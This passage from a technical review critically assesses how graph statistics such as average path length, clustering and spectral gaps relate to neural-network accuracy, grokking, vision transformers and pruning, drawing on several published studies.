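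The same graph has a transitivity of only 0.03. It has 50 triangles and 5,050 connected triples, and transitivity is three times the number of triangles divided by the number of triples, or 150/5,050. This equals the graph's density, so by this measure it is no more clustered than a random graph of the same density. *Core-satellite Graphs* (Estrada and Benzi, 2015) proves that the gap between the two measures widens as the graph grows, with C tending to 1 and transitivity to 0. The proof also covers graphs with several hubs and larger groups around them.

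C and transitivity can also differ widely in real networks. Estrada and Benzi list a map of the Internet with a C of 0.21 and a transitivity of 0.007, and a metabolic network with 0.67 and 0.09. A large gap between the two values is an easy-to-compute sign that a few hubs may be producing the result.

We can also detect this by comparing the graph with a better null model, which randomizes the edges but keeps every node's degree. In the friendship graph, the hub must still have an edge to all 100 other nodes, and each of those has one edge left, so they have to pair up. The result is always another friendship graph, with the same L and C. The degrees therefore determine both values, which a comparison with an ordinary random graph would not reveal.

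### Pairs with no route between them

Pruning or thresholding can split a graph into pieces, leaving some pairs of nodes with no route between them. Different ways of handling these pairs can give contradictory results. In an extreme example, removing the hub from the friendship graph leaves 50 pairs of linked nodes, with no route from one pair to another.

The strictest approach is to treat the missing distances as infinite, which makes L infinite too. Wolfram's *MeanGraphDistance* function, for example, returns infinity for any disconnected graph. A single neuron that has lost all its connections would then keep L infinite, regardless of any other changes in the network.

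According to *The structure and function of complex networks*, researchers usually average only over pairs that have a route. With this method, removing the hub from the friendship graph lowers L from 1.97 to 1, as if the network had become better connected. Keeping only the largest connected piece has the same problem. In the friendship graph, it would keep only two of the original 101 nodes, again with an L of 1. Janik and Nowak (2020) keep only the largest piece when they build graphs from brain scans in *Analyzing Neural Networks Based on Random Graphs*.

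The same review suggests the harmonic mean as a better alternative. To compute it, we average the reciprocals of the distances, counting a missing route as 0, and take the reciprocal of the result. The friendship graph's harmonic mean rises from 1.94 to 99 when the hub is removed, which reflects the damage. The harmonic mean isn't directly comparable with the ordinary L, but it seems the safest choice when pruning may disconnect the graph. With any method, the share of pairs with no route is also worth reporting.

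### Weighted versions

Weighted versions of L and C use the strengths of the connections, so they need no threshold. Calculating path length requires first converting strengths into lengths, so that stronger connections count as shorter. Software may not do this automatically. Wolfram's function, for example, treats edge weights as lengths by default, so giving it the absolute weights of a neural network would make the strongest connections the longest.

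The most common way to convert a weight w to a length is the reciprocal, 1/w, which *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure* describes as frequent in studies of the brain. Another conversion divides every weight by the largest one in the network and takes the negative logarithm of the result, so the strongest edge has length 0 and weaker edges are longer. Which of two routes is shorter can depend on the conversion. In this example, the largest weight is 1.

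| Weights on the route | Length with reciprocals | Length with minus logarithms | Product of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 4.44 | 1.31 | 0.27 |

The first route is shorter with reciprocals, but the second is shorter with logarithms. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the shortest path under the logarithmic conversion is always the one with the largest product of normalized weights. This suits neural networks better, since each weight along a route multiplies the signal. Reciprocals penalize a single weak connection more heavily, and their sum does not correspond to a product of weights.

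The normalization prevents negative lengths. Without it, a weight above 1 would give an edge negative length, and in an undirected graph we could shorten a route without limit by going back and forth along that edge. But dividing by the largest weight adds the same amount to the length of every edge, so it can change which of two routes is shorter if they have different numbers of edges. It doesn't change the ranking of forward routes between two given neurons in an MLP, which all have the same number of edges, but it can in an undirected layered graph, where routes may double back.

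The conversions also respond differently to training. If weight decay halves all the weights, reciprocal lengths double but logarithmic lengths stay the same. If only the largest weight doubles, every other edge becomes longer by 0.69 under the logarithmic conversion.

Weighted clustering coefficients have a similar weakness. A common version divides every weight by the largest in the network, then counts each triangle as the cube root of the product of its three normalized weights, instead of as 1. A triangle with normalized weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 counts as 0.5. If the largest weight in the network then doubles, every triangle that doesn't include it counts half as much as before.

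None of these versions accounts for routes that cancel out. In the three-layer example from the previous section, a signal can go from A2 to C3 by three routes. The products of the weights are −0.24 through B1, 0.14 through B2 and 0.09 through B3, which add up to −0.01. If all three middle neurons are active, A2 has almost no effect on C3. A weighted path length based on absolute values would still be calculated from the route through B1, so A2 and C3 would count as fairly close.

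Keeping the signs doesn't solve the problem, because a length can't be negative. *Temporal Geometry of Deep Networks* (Moharil, 2026) places a network's neurons in a curved space where stronger connections are shorter, so it has to predict the sign of each connection separately. Sharma and colleagues account for cancellation by adding up all the signed routes, but the sum measures effect rather than distance.

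### Other graph statistics

Several other statistics appear in the same literature and are easy to confuse with L and C.

- Node strength is the sum of the weights on a node's edges, and Moharil computes it both with and without the signs.
- Betweenness is the share of shortest paths between other nodes that pass through a given node, so it is nearly 1 for the hub of the friendship graph and 0 for every other node.
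- Closeness is one divided by a node's mean distance to all the others, which makes it a version of path length for a single node.
- Modularity scores a division of the graph into groups by comparing the share of edges that fall inside the groups with the share expected in a random graph with the same degrees.
- The spectral gap is often defined as the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian (a matrix with the degrees on the diagonal and −1 for each edge), which is zero if the graph is in separate pieces and small if it is easy to split.

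These statistics can overlap with L and C. *Relations between average clustering coefficient and another centralities in graphs* (2024), for example, derives relations between C and both closeness and betweenness. But high clustering doesn't imply high modularity, or the reverse. A graph made of two large bipartite groups can be highly modular and have no triangles.

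## Wiring imposed before training and wiring that emerges from it

The idea that L and C predict accuracy comes from experiments on network design, in which You and colleagues fixed the wiring before training so that L and C stayed constant throughout. Only a much smaller experiment was about what happens when a network learns. In it, they trained a fully connected network and looked at the graph that its weights formed.

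### Imposing 3,942 graphs

Common methods for generating random graphs cover only a small part of the possible combinations of average path length (L) and clustering coefficient (C). "Graph Structure of Neural Networks" (You et al., 2020) therefore loosens Watts and Strogatz's ring procedure so that nodes can start with slightly different degrees. The paper generates 2.7 million 64-node graphs this way, divides the range of L and C into small cells, and keeps one graph from each non-empty cell. The resulting 3,942 graphs have average degrees between 8 and 62.

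Each graph became a five-layer MLP that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The input and output layers stayed fully connected, and the graph determined the connections in between. Each network was trained from five random starts, and its errors were averaged across the five runs.

A sparse graph removes weights, which could put its network at a disadvantage. To prevent this, each sparse network has wider layers, so that it needs as many multiplications per image as the fully connected one, to within 0.5%. In an MLP, each weight takes part in one multiplication per image, so this also equalizes the number of weights. The sparsest graphs keep about a seventh of the weights between hidden layers of a given width, so their networks can have layers of nearly 800 neurons instead of 512 with the same 2.89 million multiplications. The sparser networks in this experiment are therefore also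 wider.

Training one ResNet on ImageNet took about a day on eight graphics processors, so they tested only 52 of the graphs on that dataset. They built these graphs into three versions of ResNet (a convolutional network that adds each block's input to its output) and a plain eight-layer convolutional network. A fifth model, EfficientNet-B0, has a layer with only 16 channels, so they generated 48 new 16-node graphs for it.

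### The best region

The fully connected MLP misclassified 33.34% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 32.05% for the MLP with the best graph. Jiaxuan You and colleagues report a gain of 1.4 percentage points, slightly more than the difference between these two averages. On ImageNet, the best graphs outperformed fully connected ones by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

They grouped the 3,942 graphs into 52 bins by L and C and found the bin with the lowest average error. They then tested whether each of the other bins was significantly worse, and drew the smallest rectangle that covered all the bins that were not. For the MLP, this rectangle runs from 0.10 to 0.50 in C and from 1.82 to 2.75 in L. The region they report as consistent across architectures is smaller, with C between 0.43 and 0.50 and L between 1.82 and 2.28. They call it the union of the separate regions,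 but it is narrower than the MLP's own region, so it must be closer to an overlap. The best single graph for the MLP lies outside this smaller region, with an L of 2.48.

The edges of such a region depend on noise. A bin can qualify because its networks were good, or because their errors varied too much for the test to distinguish them from those in the best bin. The rectangle may also include bins that failed the test. We can be more confident about the area outside, where every bin was significantly worse than the best.

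When either clustering (C) or path length (L) stays within a narrow range, error follows a U-shaped curve in the other. With C between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, error falls and then rises as L increases. The curves are quadratic fits, which can bend only once, so they would miss a plateau or a second dip. In an appendix, You et al. use a more flexible fit and report U-shaped relationships for further graph statistics. The statistics they tried there include average degree, which is density on another scale.

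The pattern carries over between different networks. Across the 52 bins, the errors of the MLP on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of 0.66 with those of a 34-layer ResNet on ImageNet. The effect of the wiring also appears early in training. On ImageNet, the ResNet's errors after three passes through the training data had a correlation of 0.93 with its errors after 100 passes.

### The comparison with cortex

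Jiaxuan You and colleagues also built MLPs from published maps of connections in animal brains. They describe their best graph as surprisingly similar to the biological ones.

| Wiring | Error on CIFAR-10 (%) | Margin (±) | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best graph for the MLP | 32.05 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Whole cortex of a macaque | 32.77 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 2.38 |
| Visual cortex of a macaque | 32.78 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 1.73 |
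| Cortex of a cat | 33.01 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 1.81 |
| Complete graph | 33.34 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three brain graphs beat the complete graph on average, but the cat's advantage of 0.33 points is smaller than the margin given for the complete graph. None of the three lies within the region consistent across architectures, although the graph of the whole macaque cortex lies within the MLP's own region. The resemblance also rests mainly on two measures, and graphs with very different structures can match on both. The resemblance seems to be weak evidence that brains and good artificial networks have similar wiring for similar reasons.

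### Depth and easy tasks

Changing the width of the MLP or adding two layers made little difference to which graphs did well, but reducing the MLP to three layers reversed the pattern. A three-layer network has only one round of exchange over the graph, so nodes without an edge between them can't influence each other before the output layer. You et al. suggest that sparse wiring needs more rounds to work well. The modular addition network of Minegishi et al. is about as shallow, which is a reason for caution about their later appeal to a balanced range of L and C.

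The region also disappeared in an MLP with 11 layers, and in some convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The eight-layer convolutional network had a clear best region on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 the complete graph did better than most of the sparse ones. When the researchers cut the network's width from 64 channels to 16, sparse graphs again outperformed the complete one. They argue that imposed wiring matters less when a task is easy relative to a network's capacity, because training can then produce a good enough structure by itself. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it independently.

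Yash Arya and Sang Hoon Lee followed up on depth in *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance*, using graphs of 128 nodes on CIFAR-10. All their five-layer networks with scale-free wiring (a few nodes with very many edges and many nodes with few) did better than a fully connected one. With eight layers and wiring divided into communities, every network they tested did worse than the fully connected baseline. However, that baseline's error is 33.28%, exactly the same as the five-layer fully connected network's. If it is the same network, the result shows that extra depth hurt the sparse networks, but not that a fully connected network of eight layers would have beaten them.

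Arya and Lee say their result reproduces a failure that You and colleagues reported at eight layers. But that eight-layer network was convolutional, and You and colleagues' MLP results still held at seven layers.

### Whether L and C add anything to density and width

For five-layer networks, Arya and Lee found that sparser graphs did better than denser ones, among both simple random and scale-free graphs. The best scale-free graphs were those whose degrees varied least, which makes them close to simple random graphs. The best of them improved on fully connected networks by 3%, which would be about one percentage point if the figure is relative to the baseline error. Since the clustering coefficient C is close to the density in a simple random graph, these networks improved without unusually high clustering.

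Arya and Lee attribute the advantage to sparse networks having fewer weights, which makes them less able to overfit. This can't explain the results of You and colleagues, whose MLPs all had about the same number of weights. In their experiment, the obvious alternative explanation to L and C is density combined with width. L can't be lower than 2 minus the density, so a graph with an L near 1 is dense and, under a fixed budget, has narrow layers. The complete graph therefore differs from graphs in the best region in density and width as well as in L and C.

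The U-shaped curves don't separate these properties either, because density changes along them. For example, one curve shows error against C for graphs with an L between 2 and 2.5. At one end, a random graph of 64 nodes would have a density and a C of about 0.13 to 0.16. At the other end, a ring in which each node has 16 neighbours has a density of 0.25 and a C of 0.70.

But L does seem to matter among sparse graphs. Every bin with an L above 2.75 was significantly worse than the best bin, and graphs made from a ring can only have such long paths if they are sparse. For example, a ring of 64 nodes with 14 neighbours each has a density of 0.22 and an L of about 2.8. The best graph has an L of 2.48, so it must be roughly as sparse as these, and density alone can't explain why it did better.

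The evidence for clustering (C) is weaker. Random graphs with densities from about 0.13 to 0.22 have a path length (L) between 2.2 and 1.8, so they fall inside the MLP's best region even though their C is no higher than chance. The narrower region requires a C well above the density of most such graphs, but it is based on only 52 graphs for most ImageNet models.

Arya and Lee come closer to a direct test, because they also rearranged edges while keeping the expected number constant. They divided the nodes into two to eight communities and varied the mixing parameter, the share of each node's edges that lead to other communities. Error fell as mixing increased, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.91. The correlation was strongest with eight communities. With no mixing, signals can't pass between communities until the output layer.

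They conclude that well-connected communities help a network learn. But they also note that the best results came at mixing levels where modularity is close to zero or even negative, so the best graphs were hardly divided into communities. At the extreme, with two communities and all edges running between them, the graph is bipartite and its clustering coefficient C is 0. Error fell all the way to that extreme, which is difficult to reconcile with a general benefit from clustering.

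Janik and Nowak had tested many more graph statistics in 2020, on a different kind of network. Each node is a small block of convolutions, and each directed edge carries the output of one block to a later one. They trained 1,020 of these networks on CIFAR-10, with either 30 or 60 nodes, and adjusted the number of channels so that each had about 853,000 weights. Then they compared accuracy with 54 statistics, including density, transitivity, average clustering and average path length.

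No single standard statistic was enough to identify the best networks. Several were enough to identify the worst, which had few connections and long distances between nodes. A simple chain of blocks performed worst of all. Sparse graphs with long paths also performed poorly in You and colleagues' study. Neither depth nor width identified the best networks. Width here means the largest number of blocks whose outputs the network must keep at once, not the number of neurons in a layer.

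The statistics predicted accuracy much better in combination. Janik and Nowak trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on all 54 of them. It explained 75% of the variance in accuracy among types of 60-node graph that it hadn't seen, while the best linear model explained 65%. The graph clearly carries information about accuracy, but because the forest also used density, this result doesn't show how much L and C contribute once density is known. Measuring that would require comparing the forest's predictions with and without L and C.

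Janik and Nowak devised a new statistic to characterize the best networks. It selects graphs that look elongated when drawn with connected nodes close together and that can't be split by removing a single edge. These "quasi-1-dimensional" graphs made up 68% of the top 50 networks but only 17% of the rest. They have many local connections and a clear overall direction from input to output. Other good networks didn't fit this description, and some of them closely resembled much less accurate networks in structure and statistics.

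Path length (L) therefore seems useful mainly as a warning that a sparse graph's paths are too long. Neither L nor clustering (C) has yet been shown to predict much else once density and width are fixed. The data for a better test already exist, because any two graphs studied by You et al. that have the same number of edges give networks of nearly the same width.

### The graph that a fully connected network learns

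In the experiments so far, researchers set L and C and measured accuracy. Jiaxuan You and colleagues reversed this in a single test, which they call preliminary. They trained an ordinary fully connected MLP on CIFAR-10 and extracted relational graphs from its hidden weights before and after training, at a range of thresholds.

Before training, the extracted graphs had the path length and clustering of simple random graphs, as expected from random weights. After training, their values no longer matched those of random graphs and had moved towards the best region without reaching it. Jiaxuan You and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap might explain why the fully connected network is less accurate than the best sparse one.

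Random graphs of different densities form a curve when path length (L) is plotted against clustering (C). A change in density alone would move a graph along that curve. The trained graphs moved off it, so something other than density changed.

Neurons whose weights differ greatly in size can produce high clustering even without an intricate pattern of connections. Suppose that training gives eight of the 64 nodes such large weights that each gets an edge to every other node, while the other 56 have no edges among themselves. The graph's density is then only 0.24, but its clustering coefficient C is 0.90, compared with about 0.24 for a random graph of the same density.

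There is reason to suspect something like this in a plain MLP. Its hidden neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so training has no tendency to link group 1 in one layer to group 2 in the next and then repeat that link in later layers. A neuron with unusually large weights, however, raises the edge values between its group and all the others. Comparing the trained graphs with random graphs that have the same degrees would help distinguish the two explanations, but You and colleagues compared them only with simple random graphs.

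It is also unclear how the movement relates to accuracy. The experiment covers one architecture and one dataset, and compares only the start and end of training. It doesn't include a network that memorized its training images without generalizing, so the same movement might occur whenever weights grow unevenly. Even if good imposed graphs and trained graphs had identical values of L and C, the values would describe different things. A missing edge in an imposed graph means the connection doesn't exist, but in an extracted graph it means only that the weights are below a threshold, and those weights still affect the output.

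### Graphs read from vision transformers

Chen, Du and colleagues also extracted graphs from trained networks, but on a larger scale, in *A Unified and Biologically-Plausible Relational Graph Representation of Vision Transformers* (2022). A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and passes information between them. In their main graph, each node is a patch, and the edges come from the weights that control this exchange. They ignored image content, so for models that use attention the graph depends only on the patches' positions.

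They took 21 pretrained models, froze all the weights except those of the final classifier, and measured accuracy on three sets of images. On two of these sets, accuracy was highest with C between 0.839 and 0.842 and L between 1.256 and 1.307. These values are far from You and colleagues' region, although both teams describe U-shaped relationships. If no two patches are more than two steps apart, these values of L correspond to densities of about 0.69 to 0.74, so the graphs are also much denser. The best values of L and C evidently depend on what the nodes represent.

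This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments with imposed graphs, because the 21 models differ in design, size and other ways that could affect both the graph and the accuracy. The range given for C is only 0.003 wide, which seems too precise for 21 models. Chen and colleagues also compare their graphs with animal nervous systems, and find the vision transformers' graphs close to those of rats, cats and macaques. They place You and colleagues' MLPs and convolutional networks close to worms, although You and colleagues had likened their best MLP to macaque cortex.

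In the journal version, which has the same title, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report that performance improved further when they used a better model to constrain the patch graph during training. This is closer to a causal test than a comparison of existing models. However, such a constraint can pass on much more than the two averages, L and C, because the better model's graph also specifies which patches exchange information. The improvement is therefore stronger evidence that the graph is useful than that L and C are.

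In the preprint, Chen and colleagues also follow one small vision transformer during training on ImageNet. After the first 25 passes through the data, L and C changed largely in step with accuracy, and they propose both measures as indicators of training progress. In a single run, though, many quantities that settle gradually will follow accuracy in this way. Chen and colleagues also compared versions of the same model trained by different methods, and those with longer paths and lower clustering generalized worse. Minegishi and colleagues report the opposite in the grokking networks, where L rises and C falls as generalization improves.

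## Changes in path length and clustering during training

Minegishi and colleagues (journal version, May 2025) measured average path length (L) and the clustering coefficient (C) throughout a grokking run, in which memorization and generalization are separated by thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). Measurements throughout training can show when the graph changed and whether the change came with memorization or generalization, which a comparison of the network before and after training can't.

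### The grokking network

The network has four weight matrices. The first produces the 500 values for each input. The network adds the values for a and b, and the second matrix feeds the result into the 48 ReLU neurons. The last two matrices lead from these neurons to 67 scores, one for each possible answer. Because of this addition, the network gives the same scores for 40 + 50 and 50 + 40, so the data doesn't need both orders. Of the 2,211 pairs, 884 are for training and 1,327 for testing.

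Minegishi and colleagues train the network with AdamW, a version of gradient descent that applies weight decay separately from the loss. They use a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0. With these settings, a weight that has no effect on the loss shrinks by 0.1% per step, or by about 63% over 1,000 steps. Such weights should therefore be close to zero long before the network generalizes. Test accuracy changes most between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, and generalization is complete by about epoch 25,000.

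### Path length and clustering during grokking

Path length (L) rises and clustering (C) falls as test accuracy improves, and then both settle. According to the main text, L also comes down somewhat once the network has reached a generalizing solution, but the appendix mentions only that it settles. Minegishi and colleagues take these changes as a sign that the network's connections become sparser during the search for this solution.

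This explanation is about density, which the paper doesn't report. Losing edges at random has the same two effects, so the curves may reflect little more than how many edges the graph had at each point in training.

Pruning the same share of weights at every checkpoint wouldn't rule this out. Each edge in a relational graph pools many weights, so the number of edges can still change. For example, the graph loses edges if the surviving weights become concentrated in fewer pairs of nodes. This concentration could be a real part of what the network learns, but the number of edges would measure it more directly than L or C.

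The paper also doesn't specify exactly how the researchers built the graph. By default they prune 60% of the weights. In a relational graph with 48 nodes, each pair of nodes shares at least 20 weights in the 500 × 48 matrix alone. If pruning removed weights evenly, the chance of a pair losing all 20 would be about 0.00004. Counting any surviving weight as an edge would therefore make the graph practically complete, with L and C both equal to 1, and the reported changes could not occur. The researchers must have used a further threshold or a different grouping.

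They don't compare the curves with a null model either. A simple way to build one would be to shuffle the surviving weights within each matrix at every checkpoint, then rebuild the graph and recalculate L and C. If the shuffled networks gave the same curves, the changes would come from the sizes and number of the weights, not from which neurons they connect.

Minegishi and colleagues also measured how quickly the set of large weights was changing. They used magnitude pruning to make a mask every 2,000 epochs and calculated the Jaccard distance between successive masks. To calculate this distance, divide the number of weights that both masks keep by the number that at least one keeps, then subtract the result from one. Identical masks have a distance of 0. Two unrelated masks that each keep 40% of the weights would have a distance of about 0.75, because 16% of the weights would be in both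 and 64% in at least one.

The distance peaked between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy also changed most. The researchers found similar timing in two other tasks, polynomial regression and sparse parity (working out whether the number of 1s among a few chosen bits is odd or even). They conclude that structural changes drive generalization. But the measurements show only that structure and test accuracy change at about the same time, and masks taken 2,000 epochs apart are too widely spaced to show which changed first. The weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, also falls as test accuracy rises, so it changes together with L, C and the mask in these runs.

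### The spectral gap and the Ramanujan gap

Minegishi and colleagues calculate two further measures separately for each weight matrix. Both use the eigenvalues of the adjacency matrix, a table with a row and a column for every node and an entry for every edge. Suppose we put a number on each node and then replace each number with the weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers. For a few patterns of numbers, this only multiplies every number by the same factor, and these factors are the eigenvalues.

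The spectral gap here is the largest eigenvalue minus the second largest, which differs from the gap based on the graph's Laplacian. The weighted spectral gap uses the trained weights as the table's entries, and the ordinary one uses only ones and zeros.

For a single layer, the weighted gap measures how far one pattern dominates the layer's weights. If a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and all four weights are 2, it passes on only the sum of its inputs. The two largest eigenvalues are 4 and 0, so the gap is 4. If the weight from each input is instead 3 to the corresponding output and 1 to the other, the layer also passes on the difference between the inputs. The eigenvalues are then 4 and 2, so the gap is 2.

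In the grokking run, the weighted gap widens sharply while the network memorizes and narrows as it generalizes. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that one component dominates the weights during overfitting, and that the network later uses its weights in a more balanced way. This fits the periodic weights the network develops, because a wave of a given frequency usually needs a sine and a cosine of similar strength, which would make the top two eigenvalues nearly equal.

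However, halving all the weights also halves the weighted gap. Since the weights shrink as the network generalizes, some of the narrowing may come from weight decay alone. Dividing the second eigenvalue by the first would avoid this problem.

The Ramanujan gap compares a graph with a Ramanujan graph, an ideal kind of sparse graph. In a k-regular graph, where every node has k edges, the largest eigenvalue is k. If the graph is also bipartite, the smallest is −k. The graph is Ramanujan if all its other eigenvalues have an absolute value of at most 2√(k − 1). Such a graph has few edges, but information spreads through it quickly.

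Minegishi and colleagues print this bound as √(2k − 1), which is stricter than the standard bound. For k = 10, it gives 4.36 instead of 6. Large regular graphs can't have a second eigenvalue much below the standard bound, so for k of 3 or more, no large regular graph could meet the printed one.

The gap is the bound minus the largest of these other eigenvalues, so it is negative for a graph that fails the test. Pruned layers aren't regular, so the researchers follow earlier work and use the average degree in place of k. This substitute is rough when the two sides of a layer differ greatly in size. If the 500 × 48 matrix keeps 40% of its weights, the average degree is 35, but neurons average about 19 edges on the larger side and 200 on the smaller side.

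The Ramanujan gap falls steadily from the start of training, during both memorization and generalization, so it doesn't mark the change from one to the other. Minegishi and colleagues cite a study by Hoang and colleagues in which lower values were associated with better performance. This would mean that the pruned networks that performed better were further from the ideal graph.

### The same measures when only the mask changes

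Minegishi and colleagues also report these measures for their edge-popup experiment, which started from a network that had memorized its training data and changed only the mask. Test accuracy rose from 68% at epoch 600 to 92% at epoch 2,000, while the graph measures changed as follows.

| Measure | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted spectral gap | 0.612 ± 0.05 | 0.810 ± 0.11 | 0.479 ± 0.04 | 0.358 ± 0.03 |
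| Spectral gap | 48.91 ± 5.05 | 48.51 ± 5.12 | 47.42 ± 4.97 | 47.20 ± 4.55 |
| Ramanujan gap | −2.550 ± 0.52 | −4.022 ± 0.05 | −4.335 ± 0.02 | −4.555 ± 0.01 |
| Average path length (L) | 1.964 ± 0.006 | 1.961 ± 0.002 | 1.960 ± 0.001 | 1.959 ± 0.001 |
| Clustering coefficient (C) | 0.733 ± 0.41 | 0.724 ± 0.35 | 0.719 ± 0.30 | 0.719 ± 0.28 |

L falls by 0.005 here, although it rose with test accuracy during ordinary training. The fall is smaller than the spread at epoch 600. In a 48-node graph with no two nodes more than two steps apart, adding six edges would lower L by that much. L may have risen before epoch 600, since test accuracy was already 68% by then. But accuracy then improved to 92% without any rise in L, so longer paths can't be necessary for better generalization in this network.

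The values of C don't support a conclusion in either direction. C falls by 0.014, while the spread is 0.41 at the start and 0.28 at the end. The paper doesn't explain what the spread represents. If it is a standard deviation, 0.41 is close to the maximum of 0.44 for values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.733. Nearly all the values would have to be close to 0 or 1, which would be strange for repeated runs of the same experiment. The spread could instead be over the nodes of a graph, or it could be a misprint. Even if the spread is over 48 nodes, the uncertainty in the mean would be about 0.06, four times the reported change.

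The paper also describes these numbers in two ways. In the text and caption for this experiment, they are averages over the network's weight matrices, but elsewhere L and C are properties of the whole network as a relational graph. Since C is always zero in a layered graph, the values must come from relational graphs, either one for the whole network or one for each matrix.

A random graph with 48 nodes and an L of 1.96 would have a density and a C of about 0.19. The reported C is nearly four times as high. A few hubs could produce this combination of L and C, as they do in the friendship graph, but testing this would require the nodes' degrees.

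Minegishi and colleagues write that L and C settle in a balanced range, consistent with the results of You and colleagues. If the values in the table are typical, only L is consistent with those results, because C is well above 0.50, the highest value in the best region for You and colleagues' MLP.

The other measures show that the mask did change systematically. The Ramanujan gap fell by 2.0, mostly before epoch 1,000. Edge-popup keeps a fixed share of the weights, so the bound should stay roughly constant, and the fall would then mean the second-largest eigenvalue grew by about 2. The ordinary spectral gap fell by 1.7 on average, which is consistent with this, although its spread is about 5. Growth in the second eigenvalue suggests that the surviving connections became less evenly scattered, even though L and C hardly changed.

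Using the standard Ramanujan bound would raise all four values by a similar amount but not change the trend. For the 500 × 48 matrix with 40% of its weights, the increase is 3.4. An increase of that size would make the first value in the table positive, so whether the network starts out inside or outside the bound may depend on the formula.

The weighted spectral gap changes most clearly, falling from 0.810 to 0.358 after epoch 1,000. Weight decay can't have caused this fall, because the weights were frozen. Earlier, the gap rose from 0.612 to 0.810 while test accuracy improved from 68% to 80%. During ordinary training the gap also rose during memorization, so a rising gap isn't a reliable sign that a network is memorizing.

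### Edges and closeness in a small language model

A language model's training doesn't divide as neatly into memorizing and generalizing. Rocchetti therefore compared Pythia-14M's influence graph at each of the 143 checkpoints with the model's score for the correct ending of the truncated surname. An important question was whether the graph would change when the model formed induction heads, which are pairs of attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word or word fragment and predict whatever followed it.

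In about the first 20,000 training steps, the numbers of active components and edges grew quickly, and the score rose steeply. The number of components then began to fall. Components and edges both declined again between about 60,000 and 80,000 steps, after which the score improved more gradually. Rocchetti interprets this as exploration followed by the pruning of less effective connections. Density fluctuated without a clear trend, so the remaining components were not obviously more sparsely connected than before.

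For most of training, from about step 10,000 onward, the embedding (which turns each word fragment into a list of numbers) and the first MLP block consistently had the strongest outgoing influence. The components that received the most influence changed several times. Rocchetti suggests that the model was finding more efficient routes for information, but doesn't test whether any of the components with many edges are induction heads.

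Rocchetti doesn't report L or C, but infers from closeness that the average path length between components fell during training. A node has high closeness when its mean distance to the others is short, and more and more components reached high closeness during training, at every threshold.

This inference depends on how the calculation treated edge weights, and the paper gives no conversion from influence to length. If the calculation ignored the weights, every edge counted as one step. If it used influence directly as length, stronger connections counted as longer, and closeness could have risen because influences became weaker.

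Whether the closeness calculation used edge weights affects how to interpret the result at a threshold of 1.0. At that threshold the graph should contain nearly every possible forward edge, so unweighted distances could hardly change. A rise in closeness there suggests that the calculation did use the weights, or that some edges were missing early in training.

Closeness can also rise without any path becoming shorter. Rocchetti used NetworkX, a software library whose default formula multiplies a node's closeness by the share of other nodes that can reach it. Suppose a node in a 30-node graph receives an edge from one other node, and no others can reach it. Its closeness is 1/29, or 0.03. If it later receives edges from ten nodes, its closeness becomes 10/29, or 0.34, although every path to it still has length 1. The growth in edges early in training could raise closeness in this way.

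The default closeness formula also uses incoming paths in a directed graph, but Rocchetti interprets closeness as the ability to spread information. The last layer's MLP block and several of its attention heads were among the components with the highest closeness between 10,000 and 80,000 steps. No edges lead out of that layer, so their high scores can only come from the influence they receive.

Rocchetti's results therefore don't establish that paths became shorter. Even if paths did become shorter, this wouldn't contradict the rise in L during grokking, because the two graphs have different kinds of nodes and edges. The study also has no comparison with randomized graphs.

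### Networks during pruning

Kang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Structural network measures reveal the emergence of heavy-tailed degree distributions*, pruned MLPs into lottery tickets and measured the remaining connections from one round of pruning to the next, using tools adapted from network science. The degree distribution became heavy-tailed, meaning that a few neurons had far more connections than most, and a few strongly weighted pathways came to dominate.

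As pruning became severe, the network measures changed before performance collapsed. They could be useful as a warning, but the warning may come only shortly before the collapse. Weng's (2025) slides on the study, *Neural Networks Through the Lens of Network Science*, describe results on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. One measure, ⟨w⟩, came close to its maximum in about the same round when performance began to collapse, or earlier.

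Kang and colleagues found similar patterns in human neuronal connectivity, and they call the resemblance compelling evidence that such structures are optimal for processing information. A simpler explanation seems possible. If training gives some neurons larger weights than others, magnitude pruning will leave those neurons with many connections and the others with few. The degree distribution can then become heavy-tailed even if the pattern of connections has no special advantage.

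Heavy tails also don't seem specific to lottery tickets. *Power Law in Sparsified Deep Neural Networks* (Hou and Kwok, 2018) had already reported power-law degree distributions in sparse MLPs and convolutional networks. In a power-law distribution, the number of nodes with a given degree falls as a fixed power of that degree, so there are a few very large hubs.

These findings matter for path length (L) and clustering (C) because a few hubs can produce short paths and high clustering by themselves. If grokking networks also develop uneven degrees, a null model for them would need to preserve every node's degree.

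Node pruning, which removes whole neurons, can increase a network's density. *Node pruning reveals compact and optimal substructures within large networks* (2025) describes experiments on reservoir networks, whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the output weights. Across five tasks, pruning raised the density of the internal network but lowered its average in-degree (the number of incoming edges per node). Both can happen at once because a smaller network has fewer possible connections.

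The clustering coefficient (C) of the reservoirs stayed largely unchanged, which the paper describes as preserving local clustering. But the reservoirs began as random graphs, in which C is close to the density. If density rises and C doesn't, clustering falls relative to a random graph of the same density, so a flat curve for C can be misleading without that baseline.

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for more specific patterns called motifs, which are small arrangements of nodes and edges that recur in a network. Their MLPs started with full connections between layers, and they report that learning shaped the final topology. Motifs suit layered graphs better than the clustering coefficient C does, because motifs don't have to contain triangles.

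### Training as a trajectory of graphs

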